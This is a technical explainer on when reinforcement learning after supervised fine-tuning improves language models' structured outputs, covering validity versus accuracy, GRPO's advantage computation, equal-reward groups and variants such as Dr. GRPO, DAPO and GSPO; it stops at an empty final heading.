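# When reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improves structured-output reasoning in language models, and when it does not

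## Background: structured outputs, the two training stages and what counts as a gain

A structured output is an answer that a language model must write in a fixed grammar or schema so that another program can read it. Examples include JSON records, database queries, calls to software tools, diagrams written as code and mathematical statements in a formal language. Developers commonly train models to produce structured outputs in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. How much RL adds depends on what SFT has already taught the model and, more than one might expect, on how one defines a gain.

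### What a program can check

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, set models tasks like the following. The model receives two encyclopedia paragraphs, one describing Hal Ashby as an American film director, the other describing Ciro Ippolito as Italian. The question is whether the two share a nationality, and a schema lists the fields the answer must contain and the type of each. Leaving aside a free-text field for reasoning, a right answer looks like this:

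```json
{"directors": [
    {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
    {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "Italian"}],
 "are_same_nationality": false}
```

A program can check the form of this object without any information about film directors. It tries to parse the text as JSON, looks for the required fields, and confirms that `are_same_nationality` is true or false rather than a string such as "no". An output that passes is *valid*, so the object above would still be valid if `false` were changed to `true`. Checking the content requires a reference answer in this case, and for a database query it usually requires a database to run the query on. *Accuracy* is the share of outputs whose content is right, with invalid outputs counted as wrong. A program that scores outputs by either kind of check is a *verifier*.

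For strong models, form is nearly a solved problem and content isn't. GPT-5.4, which topped the overall table when Singh and colleagues tested 21 models, passed the schema check on 99.3% of records. It got 79.8% of the individual values right, and only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. (The matching is strict: "United States" where the reference has "American" scores zero.)

Validity also depends on how strict the parser is. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) counts a line of chat before the JSON object, or a markdown fence around it, as a failure, whereas *LLMStructBench* (2026) extracts the JSON from the surrounding text before scoring it. The same model can therefore have quite different validity rates under the two methods, and training has more room to improve the lower one.

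### Imitation first, then reward

The SFT objective, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the reference answer from the dataset $D$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. The logarithm breaks up into a sum over tokens, so a closing brace and a nationality each contribute one term. Nothing in the formula marks the nationality as the part that matters. Nor does it give any credit to a different answer that would have been just as good, such as a query that joins two tables in the other order and returns the same rows.

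RL works from the model's own text. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training models after pretraining, reduces the family of algorithms to one shape of update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the model has just sampled and $\Psi$ is a number that reflects how good it was. The update makes the answer more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most recipes also add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy saved before RL.

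Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeekMath* that SFT has the same form, with $\Psi$ fixed at 1 and $y$ taken from a dataset of chosen answers. In RL, the model generates the text itself, and the weight on that text can vary and be negative. A verifier that runs the query can reward either order of the join. It can also lower the probability of a fluent, well-formed but wrong record, which SFT has no direct way to do.

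SFT usually comes before RL because RL can only reinforce what the model already writes now and then. If a model never produces a tool call that the parser can read, all its attempts earn the same score, and RL has no basis for preferring one over another. A round of SFT first teaches the model the format. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Gnani, describes SFT as establishing the response format and the tool-call syntax that the RL parsers expect.

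Running SFT before RL predates the use of verifiers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) traces the order to InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained first on demonstrations and then on human preferences. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt. They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics, sampling 64 answers per question. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. The reward came from a second neural network trained to judge answers. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* replaced this network with a verification function and gave the method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

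DeepSeek made the idea famous two months later with R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, the team skipped SFT and applied GRPO to a base model, adding a score for the right answer to a score for putting the reasoning inside the prescribed tags. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The team therefore gave R1 a "cold-start" SFT stage of a few thousand examples before RL. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives another reason for the SFT stage, which is to avoid instability early in RL training, though R1-Zero is decent evidence that a strong enough base model can get through early training without it.

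R1's developers reported that it was weak at structured output. They expected to fix this quickly because an RL environment for it isn't hard to build. They were right at least about how easy it is to build one. Raj and colleagues trained their released model in four environments, one of which scores JSON outputs for validity and fit to the schema. As they describe it, that environment doesn't reward correct values.

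### Four models to compare

In *DeepSeekMath*, the base model scored 36.2% on MATH (with a few examples in the prompt), the SFT model 46.8%, and the final model, after RL, 51.7%. RL therefore supplied 4.9 of the 15.5 points gained. If only the first and last scores were reported, readers would tend to credit RL with the improvement, because it came last and is the more interesting stage.

Separating the contributions takes four models, all scored on the same test:

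- the *starting model*, before either stage;
- the *SFT model*;
- *RL alone*, meaning RL applied directly to the starting model;
- SFT followed by RL.

The gap between the last model and the SFT model is what RL added. The gap between the last model and RL alone is what SFT contributed to the final result, and if it is near zero, collecting the SFT examples was unnecessary. Complete results for all four models are scarce. The development record in *DeepSeek-R1* includes them for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and includes three of the four for IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about its answer.

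| Arm | DeepSeek's model | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | V3-Base | 15.6 | – |
| SFT model | R1-Dev1 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| RL alone | R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| SFT, then RL | R1-Dev2 | 74.0 | 72.0 |

On AIME, the last row is 58.4 points above the first, and RL after SFT accounts for 15.0 of those points. RL alone scored higher than SFT followed by RL, but this doesn't show that SFT did harm, because the two RL runs weren't matched. R1-Zero could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens late in training, and its score jumped when the team raised that limit. The other run had a limit of 32,768 tokens and an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. On IF-Eval, the SFT model beat RL alone by 25 points, and RL after SFT added only 0.3. Structured-output tasks require both reasoning and instruction following, so there is no reason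 to expect the results in either column to carry over fully.

Even with all four models, one weakness of the comparison is that the result may depend on the starting model. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) compares SFT alone with RL alone for tool use, but cautions that its starting model had already been through RL, so the result could differ with an earlier checkpoint.

The quality of the SFT also matters, because poor SFT makes RL look more effective. In *PriFT* (2026), ordinary SFT produced a weaker model that then gained a lot from RL, while an alternative called DFT produced a stronger model that gained less.

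RL also adds more training, so a strict test would compare it with an SFT model given further training that takes less compute. One option is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own answers that the verifier accepted. Shao and colleagues ran this control on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and GRPO outperformed both it and a stronger version that drew fresh samples during training.

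### Splitting a gain into form and content

Because an invalid output counts as wrong, accuracy factors exactly:

$$P(\text{accurate}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid})$$

An SFT model whose outputs are valid 90% of the time and, when valid, correct 70% of the time has an accuracy of 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%. If RL raises validity to 99% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 0.99 × 0.70 = 69.3%, a gain of 6.3 points without any improvement in reasoning. If validity stayed at 90%, correctness among valid outputs would have to rise from 70% to 77% to produce the same gain. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a table that reports only accuracy.

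The example assumes that the newly valid outputs are right as often as the old ones. Often they won't be, since hard prompts plausibly break the format more. If only 30% of the newly valid outputs are right, accuracy reaches 65.7%, and correctness among valid outputs falls from 70% to about 66%, even though no answer has got worse. A drop in this second factor after RL is therefore weak evidence of damage, and some improvement may be hidden when it doesn't change.

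*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) addresses this with an upper bound. If well-formed answers are at least as likely to be right as malformed ones, the original model's rate of correct answers, counting malformed ones, is at most its accuracy divided by its validity. In the example, that is 63/90, or 70%. The trained model scores 69.3%, so the measured gain alone does not establish any improvement in reasoning.

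Most of the gain that Raj and colleagues saw on MATH after applying RL to an SFT model came from form, as the model learned to put its final answer inside the LaTeX box where the grader looks for it. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 85.8%. Boxed answers rose from 2,911 to 4,612 of 5,000, while accuracy among boxed answers rose from 86.4% to 92.2%. The increase in boxing accounts for 81% to 83% of the gain, depending on which factor one changes first, or 94% if one looks for the box only after removing the model's reasoning.

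*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found the same thing by changing the grader. Lyu took released pairs of models, each a base model and the model trained from it by RL alone, and scored their stored outputs twice, first with answer-reading code copied from public repositories and then with a single reader that accepts a stated answer whether or not it is boxed. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain across four 7-billion-parameter pairs was 22.5 points with the public code and 4.0 with the single reader. On a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. The prompts and some of the pairings of reader and test were Lyu's own, so the figures don't directly correct published scores.

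For a mathematics benchmark, a gain of this kind is close to a measurement error. For structured outputs it is real, because a program can't use a record that won't parse. But RL has simpler alternatives here. SFT also teaches format, and *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the grammar as the model writes, needs no training. Constrained decoding doesn't supply the content, though. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, it raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, while answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In *The Format Tax* (2026), validity rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy, graded without regard to format, fell slightly from 57.3% to 55.7%. To be worth adding after SFT, RL mostly has to improve the second factor.

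### Headroom and pass@k

*Headroom* is the gap between a model's current score and the maximum. The SFT model in the example scores 63%, so it has 37 points of headroom. Perfect validity would recover 7 of those points if correctness stayed at 70%, and the other 30 would require better content. The practical maximum is usually slightly below 100% because reference answers contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3% in their text records, even after people and a second model had reviewed them.

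Some of the missing content may be within the model's reach already. *Pass@k* is the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* sampled outputs is right. To estimate it for one prompt, draw *n* samples, count the *c* right ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random handful of *k* includes a success; then average over prompts. With 50 right answers in 200 samples, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this formula over the tempting shortcut of plugging the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives answers that are consistently too low.

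A model with low pass@1 and high pass@k can produce the right output but usually doesn't, and RL seems best suited to improving such a model. Shao and colleagues found that RL improved the accuracy of the majority answer across samples but did not change pass@k, so they concluded that it had mainly made existing right answers more likely. By contrast, Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems chosen to resemble the test and raised pass@8 on the 2025 AIME from 40% to 62%. Pass@k before RL is therefore better treated as a first estimate of how much RL can improve a model than as an upper limit.

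## How GRPO turns scores into learning, and when it learns nothing

An RL algorithm makes right outputs more common by using scores to change the model's weights. GRPO compares the scores of outputs for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its outputs score the same, which is common.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks for a database query. GRPO samples a *group* of $G$ outputs for that prompt from the current model. The verifier runs each query and gives a reward of 1 if the rows match the reference and 0 if they don't. Say $G$ is 8 and one query is right.

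GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each output, which is how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875}$, or 0.331. The right query gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. (Some implementations use $G-1$ in place of $G$ in the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) With seven right and one wrong, each right query would get +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general form. If a share $\hat p$ of the group is right, the right outputs get $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and the wrong ones get $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces rare successes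 and strongly discourages rare failures.

GRPO derives from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each output's score with a prediction from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues replaced that prediction with the group's average score, which saves the memory and computation the second network needs.

Every token in an output receives the output's advantage. If a well-formed record has one wrong nationality in it, GRPO pushes down the braces along with the nationality. This is less harmful than it sounds. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so wherever all eight outputs begin with the same tokens, the pushes on those tokens cancel (exactly, if the outputs are equally long). What survives is the difference between the right outputs and the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One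 Number*, make this precise for 0/1 rewards. Leaving aside the weighting by length, the first update on a prompt with $k$ right outputs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average, over the right outputs, of the direction in weight space that makes each one more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. The fraction in front is the group's standard deviation again. It is 0.331 with one right output in eight and 0.5 with four.

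Sampling is expensive, so many recipes make several updates from one batch of outputs. After the first of these, the current model $\pi_\theta$ is no longer the model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the outputs. GRPO tracks the gap with a *probability ratio* for each token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of output $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it in that output. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since sampling. The algorithm *clips* the ratio to a range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ commonly 0.2. At that setting, once a token in a correct output has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective for this batch. The same is true of lowering the probability of a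 token in a wrong output once it has become 20% less likely. Clipping doesn't block updates in the opposite direction, so if a token in a correct output has become less likely, the update still raises its probability.

The last ingredient is the KL penalty. Its reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model, and Shao and colleagues estimate the drift from it at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

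with both probabilities taken at that token. This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the current model has doubled a token's probability, for instance, it is 0.19. The clipped ratio, the advantage and the penalty then combine into one term per token:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

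Training maximises the average of this term, taken first over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs in the group:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over prompts and sampled groups, $|y_i|$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided.

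The original experiments used $\beta = 0.04$ and a single update per batch. With a single update, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. Apart from the averaging over tokens, the reward part then reduces to Lambert's update for the whole family of algorithms, with the advantage as $\Psi$.

### When every output gets the same score

If all eight queries are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and each reward minus the mean is 0. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and the differences are 0 again. If the verifier gives half credit to a query that runs but returns the wrong rows, and all eight queries do this, the mean is 0.5 and the differences are still 0.

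The standard deviation is zero in all three cases, so the advantage formula gives 0/0, which is set to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that if every output in a group gets the same reward, the reward part of the objective has zero gradient. Eight perfect outputs therefore have the same effect as eight completely wrong ones, and only the KL penalty is left to update the model, pulling it back towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. When the model trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

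A group has to be *mixed*, meaning that its rewards are not all equal, before GRPO can learn from it. For a 0/1 reward the chance of this is easy to derive. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled output for the prompt is right. The $G$ samples are independent, so all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Neither happens with probability

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

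With eight outputs, the chance of a mixed group is 7.7% at $p = 0.01$, 99.2% at $p = 0.5$ and 7.7% again at $p = 0.99$. *PATS* (2026) confirms by differentiation that the maximum is at $p = 0.5$, but notes that real tasks depart from the idealised model, so the formula doesn't determine the best difficulty for training. Since $1-(1-p)^G$ is the prompt's pass@G, the chance of a mixed group is pass@G minus the chance that every output is right. For hard prompts, the chance that every output is right is negligible, so pass@G is practically the share of groups that GRPO can use.

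| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 83.2% | 97.2% | >99.9% |
| 0.50 | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

Larger groups help a lot in the upper rows, but they can't help at $p = 0$. RL has no reward signal there, as Liu, Chen and colleagues note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). This may be why RL alone failed in UML-CoT, an experiment on diagrams written as code.

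The $p$ in the formula is the model's success rate on a single prompt, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that rate. If a model with 50% accuracy succeeds half the time on every prompt, nearly every group of eight contains both successes and failures. If it always succeeds on half of the prompts and always fails on the rest, no group is mixed, and the model learns nothing from GRPO even though its accuracy could still rise by 50 points.

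Real data lies between these extremes. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems for which other researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. (Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%.) The model had got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong on 11.2% of the problems. These percentages won't carry over to JSON extraction, because they come from mathematics problems and a model that had not been through SFT on them. SFT could well increase the share of problems that give no signal, since long SFT can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, and some SFT models repeat the same error in every sample.

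The number of mixed groups also changes during training. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that the share of prompts with all outputs correct rises steadily during a run. RL on a fixed set of prompts therefore leaves fewer mixed groups to learn from over time, and a run that has stopped improving may have run out of them.

Even a group with mixed scores can be a poor sample. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from groups of eight outputs with the update that very large groups would give. For a prompt that the model gets right half the time, groups of eight give 93% of the large-group update. At a 5% success rate they give 54%, and reaching 95% would take 69 outputs. A uniform group size therefore uses more outputs than necessary on prompts of medium difficulty and too few on hard ones.

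### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Return to the eight queries, but let the verifier give partial credit. Seven queries score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, perhaps because a column name happens to overlap slightly more with the reference. The mean is 0.50125 and the standard deviation is 0.00331. The advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, exactly as when one query was right and seven were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so within a group of this shape a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1. (Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this only matters once the differences are about as small as the constant.)

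If one of the seven were fully right instead, the rewards would be 1, 0.51 and six times 0.50. The right query would get +2.65, the one at 0.51 would get −0.33 and the others −0.39, so the 0.01 difference in reward would now have little effect. Trivial differences are therefore amplified only in groups with no larger ones, which for a hard prompt means groups without a right answer. With a 0/1 reward, those groups would contribute nothing to training. With partial credit, they contribute at full strength, whether or not the difference between the outputs means anything.

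Dividing by the standard deviation has a much smaller effect when the reward is either 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items to users, shows that for groups of eight the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant, which is the ratio of the two standard deviations above, 0.5 and 0.331. When the reward averages the votes of 40 people, the scaling can amplify a single vote fortyfold. One of the study's runs with such a reward diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with the same kind of reward once the recipe also controlled output length, and the study describes the amplification as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

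Other work supports the distinction between the two kinds of reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates noisiest on prompts whose rewards vary least. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved the quality and variety of free-form text under a learned, noisy reward, but made little difference on mathematics with 0/1 rewards. A verifier that scores a record by its share of matching fields falls between these two kinds of reward. It is deterministic, like a mathematics grader, but small differences in its scores may reflect spelling or word choice more than content.

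The division also changes what GRPO optimises across prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with 0/1 rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than the average success rate $p$. Both are highest when the model gets everything right, but the arcsine objective gives more weight to gains on prompts where $p$ is near 0 or 1, because its curve is steep there. An extra percentage point of success at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$ counts 2.3 times as much as one at $p = 0.5$, though the extra weight at $p = 0.95$ has no obvious benefit.

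Dropping the division can fail badly for tool calls, even though it seems like the obvious fix. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to call tools, without adding an SFT stage. The reward was the sum of two scores: 0 or 1 for following the prescribed layout, and between −3 and 3 for calling the right tool with the right parameters. They ran each method five times.

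| Training | Correct layout (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | 17.88 |
| GRPO | 76.33 | 30.18 |
| GRPO without the division | 0 | 29.26 |
| GDPO | 80.66 | 32.81 |

Without the division, the model did not learn the layout at all. Its accuracy held up, so the benchmark evidently doesn't require that layout. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. Scale may also be a reason. The correctness reward spans six points and the layout reward one, so without the division, groups that differ only in layout produce comparatively small updates. The amplification that is a nuisance when scores differ by 0.01 because of spelling was useful here.

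Keeping the division by the standard deviation also causes a problem when the reward is a sum of several rewards. In a group of two outputs, total rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce the same advantages, even though the better output earned one reward in the first case and two in the second. GDPO preserves this difference by dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, then rescales the result over the whole batch. It beat GRPO by 4.3 points in layout and 2.6 in accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 0.6 and 1.7 points on a 3-billion-parameter one.

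### What the main variants change

*Dr. GRPO*, which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in March 2025, drops both the division by the standard deviation and the factor $1/|y_i|$, which spreads an output's advantage over its tokens. With that factor, each token in a wrong 400-token output gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. GRPO therefore does little to stop wrong answers from growing longer, while it pushes right answers to be short. On a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO while maintaining accuracy on mathematics. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, that result is weak evidence about the division alone. Bay and Yearick isolate the division in a simulation with 6,000 one-parameter "prompts". On the hardest quarter of these, the success rate reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it in the same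 number of steps. A language model shares weights across prompts, so the gap there may be a different size.

*DAPO*, also from March 2025, keeps the division and deals with equal-reward groups directly. It samples more prompts than it needs, throws out those whose outputs are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. It also raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to let unlikely tokens rise more. The clip limits relative change, so at 1.2 a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. In early runs with the symmetric clip, the outputs in some groups became nearly identical, and such groups rarely contain both right and wrong answers. Finally, *DAPO* weights all tokens in the batch equally, treats over-long answers more carefully and removes the KL penalty.

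Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, ordinary GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. The team then added the other changes one at a time, which raised the score to 42%, and added resampling last, which raised it to 50%. Resampling therefore added 8 points on top of the other changes, but its gain might have been different if the team had added it earlier.

Resampling requires extra generation. At $p = 0.01$ with groups of eight, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 outputs, to find a mixed one. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises the method for this and instead predicts each prompt's difficulty before sampling. The DAPO team had already argued that a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway, and their run reached the same accuracy sooner with resampling. That argument would be weaker for structured outputs without long reasoning. Resampling also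 can't teach the model anything about a prompt it never gets right, because it replaces that prompt with another. With partial credit, the choice of filter matters too. DAPO filters on whether answers are right, which would discard the group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51, while a filter that removes only groups with identical rewards would keep it.

*GSPO*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, changes the probability ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that since the reward belongs to the whole output, the ratio should too. They replace the ratios for single tokens with

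$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The clip then keeps or drops whole outputs, and its range is far narrower, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. Suppose that one token in a right output of 100 tokens has become 50% more likely and the rest haven't changed. GRPO drops that token from the update. In GSPO the ratio is 1.004, so the whole output drops out. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in the team's comparison and still learned faster from the same amount of computation.

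GSPO mainly helps by stabilizing the training of mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks. After a single update, about 10% of the sub-networks chosen for a given output could be different, which made the token ratios fluctuate so much that GRPO needed a special workaround to converge. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO's explanation on a mixture-of-experts model by removing the sequence ratio as a weight while still clipping whole outputs. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, so the benefit seems to come from the clipping. GSPO doesn't help with the problem of equal scores, because it computes advantages exactly as GRPO does.

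| Method | Divides by the standard deviation | Equal-reward groups | Ratio and clip range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | No reward signal | Per token, typically 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | No reward signal | Per token, as in GRPO |
| DAPO | Yes | Replaced by resampling | Per token, 0.8 to 1.28 |
| GSPO | Yes | No reward signal | Per output, 0.9997 to 1.0004 |

Later systems mostly combine parts of several of these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does, and takes the wider upper clip, the filtering of equal-reward groups and the equal weighting of tokens from DAPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, also drops the division and uses DAPO's clip. GSPO was used to train the Qwen3 models, and in autumn 2026 both *ACLArena* (2026), on training agents in several stages, and *Glasseek* (2026), on search agents, used it as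 their RL algorithm.

Practice differs most on the KL penalty. DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Aryabhata 2 omit it (the last partly because a reference model wouldn't fit in memory), and the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library gives a default $\beta$ of 0. Liu, Chen and colleagues reason that the penalty exists to keep the model where a learned reward is accurate, and that it is unnecessary with a rule-based verifier because such a verifier is accurate everywhere. That is reasonable for a grader of final answers but less so for a schema check, which a model can satisfy with any content. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but corrects the estimate of $D$, which is biased when the outputs come from an older copy of the model. It also excludes a below-average output from the update if the current model has diverged too far from that older copy on it.

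## Whether SFT has to come first

RL can start without SFT if the model's attempts at the same prompt already earn different rewards. Many models meet this condition for JSON when the prompt asks for it, but perhaps not for a format they have rarely seen. When researchers have skipped SFT, the results have ranged from total failure to a drop of less than two points.

### A format the model never writes

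In *UML-CoT*, Chen and Wang (2025) trained a small instruction-tuned vision-language model, InternVL 2.5-1B, to look at a photograph of a messy room and plan how to clean it. The model has to write two diagrams in UML, a notation software engineers use to show the parts of a system and the order of its operations. The first, inside reasoning tags, describes the objects in the room and how they relate. The second, inside answer tags, is the cleaning plan. Both are written in PlantUML, a text language that software can turn into pictures.

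The reward is the sum of two scores. An output earns 1 point if both pairs of tags are present. The second score is for the plan's content. The verifier looks for the markers that open and close a PlantUML diagram, reads the steps in three named sections, and uses a small language model to measure how close they are in meaning to the steps of a reference plan. Without the markers, the content score is 0. (The verifier never checks whether the code between the markers would draw.)

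When Chen and Wang applied GRPO without SFT, the model didn't produce any UML, whether or not the training data included worked reasoning, so every content score was zero. The tag score could still have varied between attempts, but training on it can only make the model better at writing tags. A plan in plain English gets a content score of zero whether it is excellent or useless, so the reward can't move the model from English towards PlantUML.

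SFT on 1,000 examples solved this, and GRPO could then start. The experiment shows that the model needed some way to produce its first diagrams. A prompt with a complete example, or constrained decoding that forces the opening marker, might also have worked, but Chen and Wang don't report trying either.

They also claim that GRPO improves on SFT, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Their two-stage model, trained with SFT and then GRPO on 2,000 further images, reached an F1 score of 0.580. F1 combines the share of reference steps that the plan covers with the share of the plan's steps that match the reference. Their three-stage model had an extra round of GRPO between those two stages, on the images used for SFT, and reached 0.590. Both models had GRPO, so the difference of 0.010 is the effect of one more round of it, and the main results table has no row for SFT alone.

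Chen and Wang compare GRPO with SFT using a separate curve, on which test scores level off after five epochs of SFT. They infer that more SFT wouldn't have helped, so the later gains must come from GRPO. But SFT left the model's backbone frozen while GRPO updated all of it, so SFT may have levelled off because it adjusted fewer weights. GRPO also used images that SFT hadn't. The small language model that supplied the reward also graded the test, so some of the gain could come from learning what that grader scores highly.

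Their update also differs from standard GRPO. They sample eight outputs and compute the advantages in the usual way, but update the model on only the best one. The best output never scores below the group's average, so the update never penalizes a bad output. It is closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a weight on each accepted output, than to standard GRPO, so even a large gain from it would be weak evidence about GRPO.

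Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report another failure without SFT. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to check mathematical solutions one step at a time. For each step, the model writes a four-part diagnosis and ends with a label, correct or incorrect. They state that GRPO without SFT doesn't converge, because the model would have to learn the diagnosis and its format at the same time, but they give no figures.

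This failure is harder to explain than the one with UML. The reward depends only on the final label, and an instruction-tuned model choosing between two labels should be right fairly often. Difficult data may have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues built their GRPO set from cases that the SFT model had got wrong at least once. After SFT, GRPO raised the score from 72.9 to 73.9 on PRMBench and from 72.3 to 74.3 on ProcessBench, two benchmarks that test whether a model can find errors in reasoning.

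### SFT on wrong answers

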